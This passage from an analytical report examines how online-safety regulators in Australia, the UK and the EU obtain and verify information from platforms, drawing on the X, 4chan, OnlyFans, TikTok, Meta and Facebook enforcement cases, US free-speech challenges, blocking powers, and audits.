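The judge accepted in X's favour that answering the notice took work, that Twitter lacked experience with such notices, and that the breach was short. He thought these points partly explained the breach and made another less likely, which reduced the need to deter X in particular. Cosoleto's *X Corp fined $650k for failing to respond to eSafety Commissioner notice* reported that X also cited the upheaval of the merger, but the judge did not include this among his reasons.

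There are grounds to think X might fail to comply again. Well before the hearing, eSafety had found that X failed to comply with the next notice, issued in June 2023 about online hate. The judge did not discuss that finding. The statute required him to consider earlier court findings of similar conduct, and no court had ruled on the second notice.

### Questions that the settlement left open

In October 2023 X said that it had answered as fully as it could, but in May 2026 it admitted that it had not. Because of this admission, no judge had to define what it means to be "capable" of answering. Justice Wheelahan counted the time saved as a reason to approve the settlement. The settlement was sensible for the parties, but it left eSafety without a precedent on the defence that companies are most likely to raise.

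The case therefore does not settle how much programming a company must do to produce a figure, or what evidence eSafety would need if a company ignored its follow-up questions. A case would be harder to decide if the company had dismissed the employees who knew how to extract the data. The company might be incapable of answering in time, but only because of its own decision, and section 57 does not expressly deal with that situation.

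The settlement also did not resolve whether X had given false answers. When eSafety brought the penalty case, it alleged that X had either failed to respond to certain questions or failed to respond "truthfully and accurately", but the declaration covers only missing and incomplete answers. The case is therefore not a finding that X lied to the regulator, or that it told the truth. The court also did not decide whether a company breaches section 57 if it completes every box in the template but some of its answers are untrue. eSafety can spot an empty box immediately, but it may need outside evidence to discover a false answer.

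### Weeks for the answers, years for the ruling

The litigation did not produce any of the answers. X supplied the missing information 29 days after eSafety's deficiency letter, but the courts took until July 2025 to settle whether X had to supply it, and the penalty came more than three years after the notice. Cosoleto reported that the October 2024 ruling ordered X to comply, but the court's only orders that day were to dismiss X's case and make it pay costs. By then, eSafety had held the supplementary answers for 17 months and had published its report on the whole round a year earlier.

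A regulator that needs information should therefore put most of its effort into the first few weeks. eSafety's quick, itemised letter of April 2023 is a good model. Such a letter costs far less than a court case, and the replies can be useful even if the company leaves gaps.

eSafety had good reason to go to court. X gave its answers "under threat of penalty", as Justice Wheelahan noted, and a company that expected no consequences might have ignored the April letter. The court case mainly helped by making that threat credible to the next company. eSafety's *X Corp penalised after failing to fully comply with transparency notice* presents the result in similar terms, as confirmation that companies serving Australians must follow Australian rules. But one case cannot show how much the threat contributed, or whether X would have cooperated in April if it had already thought of the merger argument.

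Regulators can take a simple precaution against that argument by asking the company about any merger or restructuring planned before the deadline. Twitter confirmed to eSafety that it was the right company 27 days before it ceased to exist. eSafety could have asked about such plans when it requested that confirmation.

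## Companies that refuse from abroad and the free-speech objection

X Corp fought eSafety's notice in an Australian court, but it answered many of the questions and eventually agreed to pay. By contrast, the American message board 4chan ignored two information notices from Ofcom in 2025, sued Ofcom in the United States, and has refused to pay the fines that followed. Its lawyer argues that 4chan doesn't have to answer to Ofcom because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech.

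### 4chan and Ofcom

On 27 March 2025 Ofcom's staff emailed 4chan to offer a meeting, explain the company's new duties and warn that a formal request was coming. They repeated the offer on 8 April. On 14 April Ofcom sent a notice asking for 4chan's illegal content risk assessment, which the Online Safety Act had required the company to complete by 16 March. Ofcom's *Provisional Decision* (2025) records that 4chan missed the 29 April deadline and ignored a reminder sent the next day. Ofcom opened an investigation on 10 June and sent a second notice, about revenue, on 16 June, but 4chan did not reply.

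In July, Ofcom found that 4chan had a registered agent in Delaware, Capitol Services, which receives legal documents for it. Capitol Services replied the same day that it had forwarded the papers to its contact at 4chan. After that it was hard to argue that nobody had seen them, and 4chan objects instead to how Ofcom served them. According to the law firm Katten's *Dear Ofcom your case is legally void*, 4chan argues that Ofcom should have used the US-UK treaty on legal assistance, and that an emailed order has no legal effect in America. British law allows Ofcom to serve a notice by email and treats it as delivered after 48 hours.

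Ofcom also had to show that the Act covers a company with no British office. A service is covered if it has "links with the United Kingdom", for example because it has a significant number of UK users or treats them as a target market. The evidence came from 4chan's own pitch to advertisers, in which the company claimed more than 20 million visitors a month and said 7% of its users were in the UK, the largest share after the US. That would be about 1.4 million people, while the traffic analysis firm SimilarWeb estimated between 265,000 and 360,000. Ofcom did not have to decide which estimate was right, because it considers hundreds of thousands of users significant.

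On 12 August 2025 Ofcom provisionally decided that 4chan had broken the law by ignoring both notices. On 27 August, 4chan and Lolcow, the company behind a forum called Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. On 13 October Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) reported that 4chan let the daily penalties reach their maximum of £6,000.

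The next fines were much larger. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025), an updated case page, lists three penalties of 19 March 2026: £450,000 for failing to use age checks to keep children from pornography, £50,000 for having no adequate risk assessment, and £20,000 for leaving required information out of its terms of service. Further daily penalties could add up to £48,000 by 1 June. A regulator that gets no answers can still enforce duties whose breach is visible from outside. Ofcom needed little help from 4chan to establish most of these breaches, since anyone can visit the site to see whether it checks ages and read its terms.

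In July 2026, Ofcom again asked 4chan for £520,000. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels* reports that 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster and that he had sent one before.

### The American ruling and the unpaid fines

Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed 4chan and Lolcow's lawsuit against Ofcom on 15 September 2026. Under the US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, people generally cannot sue foreign governments or their agencies in American courts. The companies relied on an exception for commercial activity, but the judge found that Ofcom had been regulating, which private businesses do not do. Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026) quotes him as saying that the companies wanted to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". The judge did not decide whether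 Ofcom had violated anyone's constitutional rights.

The shield could still be very effective. 4chan told the court that it had no presence or infrastructure abroad, so Ofcom would probably have to collect any fine in the US. The judge noted that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and cited a 1995 case in which a court rejected a British judgment on First Amendment grounds. He added that they need not enforce penal foreign judgments, even if the Constitution allows them. These remarks do not bind later courts, because the judge did not need them to dismiss the case. But the remark about penal judgments could matter a lot to regulators, because a fine for ignoring an information notice looks penal whatever the subject of the notice.

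Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee on 20 October that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would at some point have to accept that it could not recover the money. She conceded that some fines may be uncollectable, but not that Ofcom had no right to impose them, and Ofcom says it has started work on recovering every overdue fine. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) therefore goes too far in treating her statement as the end of the matter.

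Ofcom has so far collected little of the money it has fined providers. Oliver Griffiths, who runs online safety at Ofcom, counted 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million, in a letter to a House of Lords committee (*Online Safety Act*, 2026). Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, or about 2% of that amount. (The political website Guido Fawkes, quoted in Tsai (2026), *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, reported that companies had paid two of eleven fines, apparently confusing fines with providers.) Earlier, in August, Ofcom disclosed in *Freedom of Information request* (2026) that it had fined nine companies that were based abroad, or did not state where they were based, a total of £6.1 million, but it refused to reveal how much it had collected from them.

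Many of these companies are small and foreign, and some have hidden their owners by incorporating in places that keep few public records. AVS Group, which runs at least 18 pornography sites, is another company that ignored Ofcom's information requests. Ofcom fined it £50,000 for that and £1 million for failing to check users' ages, and by March 2026 it had missed the deadline to pay, according to MLex's *Porn company AVS fails to pay UK online safety fine* (2026). To recover such a debt, Ofcom may have to hire investigators to find out who owns the company and where its assets are.

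### Compelled speech

The First Amendment bars American governments from silencing people or forcing them to speak, and it protects companies too. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression, much like a newspaper editor's. Few people would accept a law that made newspapers report to the state twice a year on how they choose readers' letters about immigration. A law that makes a platform report how it defines hate speech and how often it removes such posts is open to a similar objection. People disagree about where hate speech begins, so the company takes a side whether it gives a definition or replies that it has no such category. Officials who dislike the answer can denounce or investigate the company, which can most easily avoid trouble by changing its rules to suit them. The government would then have influenced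 which lawful opinions people can read, even though the Constitution would not have let it order their removal.

On the other side, governments routinely make businesses disclose information. Food companies must list ingredients, and lenders must state interest rates. People who use a platform or advertise on it also have an interest in knowing its rules and whether it applies them.

American courts apply stricter or looser tests to this conflict, and the choice of test often decides the case. When a law compels speech because of its content, courts normally use strict scrutiny, which few laws survive because the government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. A much easier test comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. It lets a government require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information"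 about the terms of their services, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome.

California's AB 587, passed in 2022, required large social media companies to publish their terms of service and report to the state's attorney general twice a year. In the reports, they had to state whether and how their terms defined categories including hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. They also had to explain how they enforced their rules and count the posts they had acted on in each category. X sued. In 2023, a district judge applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the law because he saw the reports as factual.

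The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). It reasoned that the reports were not advertising and went well beyond the terms on which X offered its service. X would have to describe its practices in the state's vocabulary, and so reveal its views on politically divisive subjects. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny and found that the reporting rules would probably fail because California had less intrusive options. For example, the state could have asked companies whether they moderated a category of content, without requiring them to publish a definition of it. California settled in February 2025, giving up the disputed reporting provisions and paying about US$345,000 towards X's legal fees, but it kept the requirement to publish terms of service.

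New York had passed a similar law, the Stop Hiding Hate Act, in December 2024. It covers companies with annual revenue above US$100 million and sets penalties of up to US$15,000 per violation per day. X sued in June 2025, arguing that New York had copied the provisions that the Ninth Circuit had just rejected. X also had evidence about motive, because the bill's sponsors had declined to meet it to discuss changes and cited Elon Musk's record on content moderation as a reason. This supports the worry that officials want such reports so they can pressure particular companies.

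The Ninth Circuit's ruling does not bind federal courts in New York, and other appeals courts have been more tolerant of disclosure requirements. In 2022 the Eleventh Circuit allowed Florida to require platforms to publish their moderation standards, but not to explain every removal, which it considered too burdensome. The Fifth Circuit upheld a Texas law that required both explanations and regular reports. The Supreme Court set aside both judgments in 2024 because the lower courts had not examined the full range of services the laws covered. It did not decide how much governments can require platforms to disclose.

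### Facts and opinions in a regulator's questions

Under these rulings, regulators are safest asking for facts that do not depend on a contested definition, such as the number of moderators who read Arabic or the median time to answer a complaint. Questions about child sexual abuse material are also fairly safe because it is illegal almost everywhere, and a company takes no political position by describing how it detects such images. eSafety's February 2023 notice to Twitter was about this material. Its June 2023 notice, about online hate, would have been much harder to defend in an American court.

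Reporting numbers can also force a company to express an opinion. AB 587 required counts of posts in categories the state had chosen, so a company could not report a count for "disinformation" without first deciding what qualified. A regulator can reduce this problem by asking for figures under the company's own headings, but figures from different companies are then hard to compare, and comparison is often why the regulator wanted them.

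Keeping the answers confidential may also help, because the company then does not have to take a public position. But confidentiality does not guarantee that a demand will survive a legal challenge. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities disclose their major donors to the attorney general, even though the state did not intend to publish the names.

By these standards, 4chan has a stronger free-speech case for withholding a risk assessment than for withholding its worldwide revenue. Revenue is a fact, but a risk assessment is closer to an opinion because it requires the company to judge how likely its users are to meet content that is illegal in Britain, some of which would be lawful in America. 4chan also invoked the Fourth and Fifth Amendments, which limit searches and guarantee due process, and Section 230, an American statute that protects websites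 from liability for what their users post.

All of these arguments depend on which country's law applies. In *The Ofcom Files, Part 4* (Byrne, 2025), the lawyer told Ofcom that his clients "don't answer to you" because of the First Amendment. According to Katten's *Lessons Learnt from Ofcom's First Enforcement of the Online Safety Act*, Ofcom replied that the First Amendment binds the American government and not foreign bodies. Ofcom is surely right that the US Constitution does not limit what the British Parliament can require of services used in Britain. But a British order is of limited use if the company's money and staff are all in a country whose courts won't enforce it.

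### Pressure from the US government

Since 2025 the US government has taken the companies' side. That February, President Trump told officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and rules burdened American companies, and to examine whether British or EU practices undermined free speech. In May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials who censor Americans. In December, the State Department applied the policy to five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the DSA. The others worked for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

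In August 2025 the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, warned large technology companies that they might break American law if they censored Americans or weakened Americans' privacy to satisfy foreign governments. The House Judiciary Committee had already subpoenaed several of them for their communications with foreign regulators. Its chairman, Jim Jordan, later asked eSafety's Inman Grant to testify. Because of the subpoenas, questions that a regulator asks in an information notice and means to keep confidential could end up in a congressional report.

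Two bills in Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would remove the immunity that protected Ofcom from 4chan's lawsuit, letting Americans sue foreign regulators over orders that restrict speech. Byrne has campaigned for the GRANITE Act, which is before both the House and the Senate. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in January 2027. If either became law, a regulator would have to weigh the cost of an American lawsuit before sending even a routine questionnaire to a small American website.

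The regulators reply that they are only governing their own territory. Ofcom's position is that the Act protects people in the UK and does not require platforms to restrict what people see elsewhere (Wilkins, 2026, *Ofcom fines online discussion platform 4chan*). The European Commission defended the EU's sovereign right to regulate its own market and condemned the visa bans. Enforcement also continued, with Ofcom imposing its largest fines on 4chan while the American lawsuit was pending and eSafety obtaining its penalty against X in May 2026. It is harder to know whether regulators held back notices they might otherwise have sent.

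### Blocking and other ways to act without the company

When a company will not answer or pay, a regulator can turn to the businesses that connect it to local users. With a court's approval, Ofcom can make internet providers block a site in the UK, or make payment and advertising companies withdraw their services from it. The Act calls these "business disruption measures", and they apply to firms that usually have British offices and assets, so Ofcom does not need an American court to enforce them.

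Byrne accepted in October 2026 that Britain has a sovereign right to block a site within its own borders, and wrote that 4chan had "already priced that in". He objects to making an American company help. He also pointed out that people can get round a block with a VPN, which hides their location. But many casual visitors will not bother, and a site that sells advertising on the strength of its British audience would lose some of its income.

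Another case showed the legal limits of these measures. In May 2026 Ofcom fined the US-based provider of a suicide forum £950,000 and began preparing to ask a court to block it. The forum then closed a gap in the geoblock it used to keep out UK visitors. Ofcom (2026) concluded in July that it could no longer apply for an order, because the Act requires an ongoing breach. The fine was unpaid, but as Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn't pay a fine* (2026) explains, non-payment alone is not a ground for blocking. The owners could remove the geoblock at any time, and Ofcom would then have to start preparing its application again.

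4chan's position is different because its breaches were continuing when Ofcom fined it in March. Failure to answer an information notice is a breach of an enforceable requirement, so in principle it might support an application. But Ofcom says it seeks these orders in the most serious cases, taking account of the risk of harm to people in the UK. A missing revenue figure doesn't directly harm anyone, so an application against 4chan would be much stronger if Ofcom based it on the absence of age checks.

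Griffiths suggested letting courts grant an order in advance, for use if a site removed its geoblock, and letting them block a site over an unpaid fine. He also wanted a lower standard of proof for urgent interim orders, and orders that extend automatically to copies of a blocked site at new addresses. The proposal on unpaid fines seems the most useful for information notices, since a company that ignored even a small fine for not responding could have its site blocked. But it would also let the state cut off lawful speech over a debt, so a court would need to consider what else is on the site.

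Less formal measures can work faster. After Ofcom's investigation, the major search engines removed links to the suicide forum, and Ofcom told internet providers that net neutrality rules did not stop them from filtering suicide material. Neither step required a court order, which is also a reason for caution, because the site's owner has no hearing at which to object.

Ignoring an information notice is also a criminal offence in the UK. Katten's *A Byrne storm is brewing* notes that individuals abroad could face prosecution and risk arrest if they travelled to Britain. It also mentions that British judgments could be recognised abroad under a 2019 international convention, but that convention excludes administrative matters, so it may not cover a regulator's fine.

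Regulators can also help one another. eSafety and Ofcom both belong to the Global Online Safety Regulators Network, and British law allows Ofcom to share information with certain overseas counterparts. If a company ignores Ofcom but has an office in Ireland, the Irish regulator may be able to obtain the records, provided that its own law gives it grounds to request them. This would not have helped much with 4chan, which says it has no presence outside the US.

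None of these measures produces the missing information. A block reduces the harm to local users, but the regulator still doesn't know what the company does, and a company that has lost its British audience has even less reason to answer the regulator. Blocking is therefore more useful as a threat to a company that wants to stay in the country.

Most large platforms want to stay. By Byrne's count, Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and only four refused, all of them his clients. Some of the others may have geoblocked the UK or not replied, so the figure does not show that nearly 200 complied. In February 2026 Ofcom sent notices to Meta, TikTok and X asking for detailed moderation figures, including how many users had been exposed to harmful content. All three challenged the demands in the High Court in London. Ofcom's chairman, Ian Cheshire, told MPs on the Digital, Culture,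 Media and Sport Committee that two Ofcom lawyers were facing 50 from the companies (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Ten days later, The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026) reported that the companies had lost.

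## Answers that turned out incomplete or false

When 4chan ignored Ofcom, Ofcom knew it had no answer, but a wrong answer is harder to spot because it looks like a right one. A regulator may publish it or act on it before anyone notices. Ofcom published a false figure about OnlyFans in October 2022 and did not learn it was false for 15 months.

### Figures that nobody had checked

OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for pornography, uses software that estimates a new user's age from a live selfie. Because the software makes mistakes, the site sets a "challenge age" above 18, and anyone estimated to be younger than that must prove their age another way. If the software estimates that a 17-year-old is 21, the site will ask for more proof if the challenge age is 23 but let the teenager in if it is 20.

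In June 2022 Ofcom asked the site's owner, Fenix International, how its trial of the software had worked. According to Ofcom's *Final Decision* (2025), the first reply lacked detail, so Ofcom asked again, and on 5 September Fenix answered that the challenge age was 23. Fenix repeated the figure in August 2023 in reply to a second notice and called its approach cautious. The real setting was 20, because a contract programmer had entered the wrong number when the tool went live in November 2021.

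Nobody at Fenix noticed until 3 January 2024, when the software's supplier gave a presentation with the true figure on its slides. Fenix raised the setting to 23 on 16 January, lowered it to 21 three days later, and told Ofcom on 22 January. The setting had been wrong for 26 months, and Ofcom had had the wrong answer for more than 16. Ofcom had also been investigating whether the age checks protected children well enough, but it closed that part of the case in February 2025. In March it fined Fenix £1.05 million, after a 30% discount for settling, for the wrong answers alone. Fenix would have avoided the fine if it had told Ofcom that the setting was 20.

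TikTok gave Ofcom inaccurate figures that made the company look worse than it was. In July 2023 Ofcom asked how many people used Family Pairing, which lets a parent control some settings on a teenager's account. On 4 September TikTok sent daily counts of linked accounts in the UK from April to June. Ofcom's *Final Decision* (2024) records that on 31 October the regulator sent TikTok the information it planned to publish in a report on child safety and asked it to confirm that the figures were accurate. On 10 November a team at TikTok noticed anomalies in the system that produced them. Three days later TikTok asked Ofcom to keep the figures confidential, but said nothing about their accuracy. The team that had found the problem alerted a second team on 18 November, and TikTok told Ofcom about it on 1 December. Ofcom had to cut the figures from its report, which came out on 14 December.

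TikTok took until 28 March 2024 to supply new data, which showed that the old figures had been too low. The new data covered February 2024, not the quarter that Ofcom had asked about. On another question, about how well parents knew of the feature, TikTok could not produce accurate figures at all. Ofcom fined it £1.875 million in July 2024, after a 25% discount for settling. (The last page of the decision orders TikTok to pay £1,850,000, presumably a typing error.)

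The latest case concerns WhatsApp Business, which companies use to message their customers. Ofcom was studying the market for business text messages, and Meta gave inaccurate answers to five questions in two notices, dated July 2024 and June 2025. Reuters' *Meta fined by UK regulator over repeated inaccuracies in WhatsApp Business data* (2026) reported that Ofcom had asked for information including message volumes and revenues, and that some errors went uncorrected for up to 11 months. On 9 November 2026 Ofcom fined Meta £450,000, which included a 25% discount. Reuters attributed the discount partly to the fact that Meta had not benefited from the errors, but Ofcom's *Investigation into Meta’s compliance with statutory requests for information* (2026) mentions only the admission and settlement. Ofcom's summary does not explain how the errors arose.

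### Google's general answers

Google received a notice about child sexual exploitation in February 2023, in the same round as Twitter. eSafety criticized Google's answers as vague but did not accuse it of saying anything untrue. *The Register*'s report, *Australia threatens X with fine, warns Google, for failure to comply* (2023), quotes eSafety's finding that some answers were "not relevant, or generic, where specific information was sought". Google had also combined information about several services when eSafety wanted it for each one.

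A combined figure can be accurate and still mislead. For example, a company might run two services, one that receives 90,000 abuse reports and handles each in an hour, and another that receives 10,000 and takes ten days over each. The company-wide median would be one hour, which would give readers no sign of the delays at the second service.

Google explained that it could not provide the detail by the deadline, and it was open to feedback. On 3 October 2023 eSafety gave it a formal warning, about six months after the answers were due if Google had the same deadline as Twitter (now X). The eSafety Commissioner's one-page *Formal Warning* (2023) states that Google had been capable of complying but does not identify the questions it failed to answer properly, so outsiders cannot judge how much was missing. Fortune (2023) reported that eSafety considered X's failure, which included blank answers,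 "more serious". Google's willingness to discuss the gaps may also have helped it avoid a fine, although the warning does not give that as a reason.

### What Facebook's staff knew

In August 2014, Facebook asked the European Commission to approve its purchase of WhatsApp. One issue was whether Facebook could automatically match people's accounts on the two services, which would make WhatsApp data more useful for advertising. Facebook said in its notification that it could not do this reliably. It repeated the claim on 23 September, in reply to a question the Commission had sent five days earlier. The Commission approved the deal on 3 October.

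Facebook itself revealed the error, apparently unintentionally. The European Commission's *Final Report of the Hearing Officer* records that on 30 June 2016 Facebook submitted a paper about planned product improvements that relied on a form of matching. Facebook wrote that this matching "was not widely available in 2014", so it was presumably available to some extent. Within a month the Commission issued a formal decision demanding an explanation, and in August it received internal documents. That month WhatsApp also announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities.

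The European Commission's press release *Mergers* (18 May 2017) announced a €110 million fine on Facebook for providing misleading information. The Commission found that matching Facebook and WhatsApp accounts was already technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew this. Facebook's answers had stood for almost two years. The fine was the first of its kind under the EU's 2004 merger rules, which allow fines of up to 1% of turnover. Simmons & Simmons' *EU Commission fines Facebook €110m for providing misleading information* pointed out that the previous rules capped fines at €50,000 for each infringement.

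The Commission originally charged Facebook with misleading it "intentionally or at least negligently". Facebook admitted negligence in March 2017, and the Commission concluded that it had been "at least negligent". The Commission therefore never decided whether anyone had meant to mislead it. The engineers who knew about matching may not have spoken to the people who wrote the answers. Or the writers may have known and hoped that the word "reliable" would protect them.

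### Which causes the evidence establishes

These cases suggest six ways for an answer to go wrong, but the evidence for some is much better than for others.

| Cause | Closest example | What is established | What is inferred or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No usable record | TikTok, on parents' awareness of Family Pairing | The tracking system was faulty and no other source had the data | Whether TikTok could have kept a backup at reasonable cost |
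| Different definitions | TikTok, on its own revenue | TikTok counted UK revenue, while Ofcom thought the law probably meant the whole European Economic Area | Whether definitions explain any of Meta's errors |
| Lawyers answering without checking the system | OnlyFans | The legal team was responsible, and an executive relied on colleagues' statements | Whether anyone asked the programmer |
| Generic answer to a specific question | Google | eSafety found that Google could have complied | Whether Google was short of time or reluctant |
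| Aggregate that hides a weak service | Google | Google combined several services | Whether any of them was weak |
| Deliberate falsehood | Facebook | Staff knew that matching was possible | Whether anyone intended to mislead |

OnlyFans is the best example of lawyers answering a technical question, but asking the engineers might not have been enough. Fenix had intended the setting to be 23, and the programmer typed 20 by accident. If the lawyers had asked him, he would probably have said 23 too. Someone needed to check the live setting or ask the supplier, which would have taken a few minutes.

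TikTok had a similar opportunity. It eventually found another data source for most of the figures, and Ofcom concluded that it should have compared the two sources before replying.

The disagreement about TikTok's revenue arose when Ofcom was calculating the fine. Ofcom did not treat TikTok's answer as a breach, and it accepted the UK figure for the time being because the fine was far below the legal maximum under either definition of revenue. If the fine had been close to the maximum, the choice of definition could have made a difference of millions of pounds.

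### Liability for an honest mistake

Ofcom, the British regulator, did not need to show fault to fine TikTok and OnlyFans. Both companies broke the Communications Act 2003, which Ofcom used before the Online Safety Act took over. The 2003 Act requires companies to provide information in the "manner and form" that Ofcom specifies. Ofcom decided that information must be accurate to meet that requirement. On that reading, an innocent mistake is a breach, and the company's state of mind affects only the penalty. No court tested this reading in either case, because both companies settled and gave up their right to appeal. The Online Safety Act removes the uncertainty by expressly requiring accuracy.

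Australia's law also uses the phrase "manner and form", and the case against X left open whether a false answer breaks that law. eSafety could use Ofcom's argument in a future case. A company might reply that Australia already has separate criminal offences for false statements, which require proof that the speaker knew the statement was false, and that Parliament would not have created a stricter rule through a phrase about format. It is hard to predict which argument a court would accept.

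The European Commission can fine a company for misleading it in a merger review only if the company acted intentionally or negligently, and the DSA sets the same condition for false replies to information requests. This condition may make little difference in practice, because a large company that gives a regulator a wrong figure without checking it will struggle to show that it took proper care.

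Criminal liability is much narrower, because giving false information is an offence under the Online Safety Act only if it is done knowingly or recklessly. Recklessness roughly means seeing a real risk that the answer is wrong and giving it anyway. Ofcom found no reason to think that TikTok or Fenix had done this, and called Fenix's conduct careless. On the same facts, neither company would have been likely to commit this offence under the newer Act. A named senior manager would probably have been safe too, because a manager can be liable for a false answer only if the company has committed the offence.

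The threat to managers may still be useful. An executive who could face prison for a reckless answer has a personal reason to ask how staff know a figure is right. After that conversation, the executive also has a harder time claiming ignorance of any doubts.

### The reward for owning up

TikTok and Fenix both reported their own errors, and Ofcom counted this in their favour. It gave TikTok's self-report "significant weight". Ofcom's *Investigation into TikTok's compliance with a statutory information request* (2023), a case page updated after the decision, says TikTok's fine would otherwise have been "significantly higher".

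Ofcom also penalised both companies for how long they took to report the problems. By Ofcom's count, TikTok waited 22 days after noticing the anomalies. TikTok had wanted to find the cause and validate new figures first, but Ofcom thought the company should have reported the problem as soon as it suspected one, especially with a report about to come out. Ofcom treated the delay as a separate breach of the duty to co-operate fully. Fenix took 18 days, which Ofcom treated as an aggravating factor. Ofcom accepted that a company needs some time for internal checks and legal advice, but did not specify how many days. A company is probably safest sending a short warning on the first day and the explanation later.

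It is less clear that the financial reward for confessing is large enough. The reward matters because Ofcom might still believe that the setting had been 23 if Fenix had not come forward. Ofcom states the discount for settling as a percentage, but it has not said how much TikTok or Fenix saved by confessing. Before the settlement discounts, their fines were £2.5 million and £1.5 million. Meta's was £600,000, although its errors were repeated and took Ofcom time to identify. The cases are not directly comparable, since Meta's concerned a telecoms market and the other two concerned children's safety. But a lawyer advising a company that has just found a mistake could not use these figures to show that confessing leads to a smaller fine.

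Companies also need an acceptable way to respond when they can't finish checking their figures by the deadline. On the day its Family Pairing answers were due, TikTok asked for two more weeks, citing staff absences and its work on complying with the DSA. Ofcom gave it four days. There is no sign that this caused the error, but a company in that position may be tempted to send figures it has not checked. Sending them late can also lead to a fine, as Ofcom fined the pornography provider Youngtek Solutions £100,000 for a late answer in May 2026. In the TikTok decision, Ofcom advises companies to send the information and clearly explain any doubts about it. A regulator could encourage this by including a box for doubts beside every figure in the template.

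### Error or evasion

These five cases show that serious errors can be innocent, but they are too poor a sample to show that most are. Ofcom found no evidence of deliberate or reckless conduct by TikTok or Fenix, and no regulator in the five cases found a deliberate lie. But TikTok and Fenix reported their own errors, which a company that had lied on purpose would be unlikely to do. Regulators also have little reason to look for intent when they can impose a fine without proving it, and a settlement usually ends the search.

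If companies made only random mistakes, about half should make them look worse. TikTok's did, because it understated how many families used its safety feature, which supports its claim that it did not intend to mislead Ofcom. OnlyFans' false figure made its age checks look stricter than they were, and Facebook's denial made its merger look less worrying, but three cases are far too few to establish a pattern.

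Even honest companies could produce data biased in their favour, because people tend to question bad news more than good. An error that made TikTok look worse lasted about three months, while errors that made OnlyFans and Facebook look better lasted 16 and 22 months. There may be other reasons for the difference, but a regulator should probably be most suspicious of a reassuring figure that nobody at the company has had a reason to query.

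A parent who read in 2022 that OnlyFans challenged anyone who looked under 23 was equally misinformed whether a programmer had made a mistake or an executive had lied. But the cause matters for what the regulator does next. It can respond to an innocent mistake by asking for the correct figure and better checks. If the company lied, the regulator has to doubt everything else the company has told it, including the correction.

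In 2014, without knowing that Facebook's answer was false, the Commission also considered what would happen if Facebook could match the accounts, and concluded that the merger would still not harm competition. Bird & Bird's *Automatic linking of Facebook and WhatsApp accounts* explains that EU law lets the Commission reassess a merger it has approved. The Commission left the approval in place because its reasoning did not depend on Facebook's answer. Other regulators could also test whether a decision would change if an answer it relies on were false. If it would, they need to check the answer before relying on it.

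## Checking answers through audits, inspections and test accounts

Ofcom learned the true challenge age on OnlyFans because Fenix admitted its error. Regulators can also check an answer in several ways that don't rely on the people who wrote it, and each way detects different kinds of error.

| Tool | What it needs | What it catches best | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to keep records | A rule that says which records to keep and for how long | False claims that a figure never existed | Storage, and a privacy risk if the records cover users | The rule omits the record that turns out to matter |
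| Audit that the company commissions | An auditor with access to staff and systems, and a standard to judge them by | Gaps between written policy and daily practice | A yearly fee and staff time | The auditor goes easy on a client |
| Expert whom the regulator appoints | A specialist without ties to the company | Faults in one particular system | A fee, and often months of work | The fault lies outside the expert's instructions |
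| Inspection | A power of entry or access, and staff who can read logs and code | Documents and settings that the company did not disclose | Disruption, and a risk to trade secrets | The servers and engineers are in another country |
| Interview | A power to summon witnesses | Who knew about a problem, and who checked the answer | Preparation time and lawyers | The witness forgets, or never knew |
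| Test account | Believable identities, devices and locations | What the service actually does to a user | Staff time, and exposure to disturbing material | The service recognises the account or treats real users differently |
| Whistleblower | An insider willing to talk, and a safe way to do it | Deliberate concealment | Often the insider's career | Nobody comes forward |

### Records that still exist when the regulator asks

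A regulator can check a company's answer about last year only if records from that year still exist. At OnlyFans, a log of changes to the challenge age would have shown that the programmer set it to 20 in November 2021. UK services must keep written records of their risk assessments, but these cover the company's reasoning and may not include its settings.

The European Commission can also order a platform to preserve documents. In January 2025 it ordered X to keep internal documents about changes to its recommender algorithms until the end of that year. An order like this can't recover anything the company has already deleted, so a standing duty to keep records is more useful for checking old answers. That duty could cover the settings of safety tools, every change to them, who approved each change, and the results of internal tests. These records take up little space and contain little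 about users, whereas a duty to keep users' messages and activity would force companies to store large amounts of personal data.

### Auditors chosen by the company

Article 37 of the DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor gives a conclusion on each duty and an overall opinion. Under the Commission's detailed rules, one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that failed one duty out of 60 would get the same overall opinion as one that failed 30. Anyone comparing platforms has to read the conclusions on individual duties.

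In the first round of audit reports, which platforms published in late 2024, some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. This was understandable, since an auditor would not want to contradict the Commission a few months before its decision, but it left readers without an independent view of the most disputed parts of the service.

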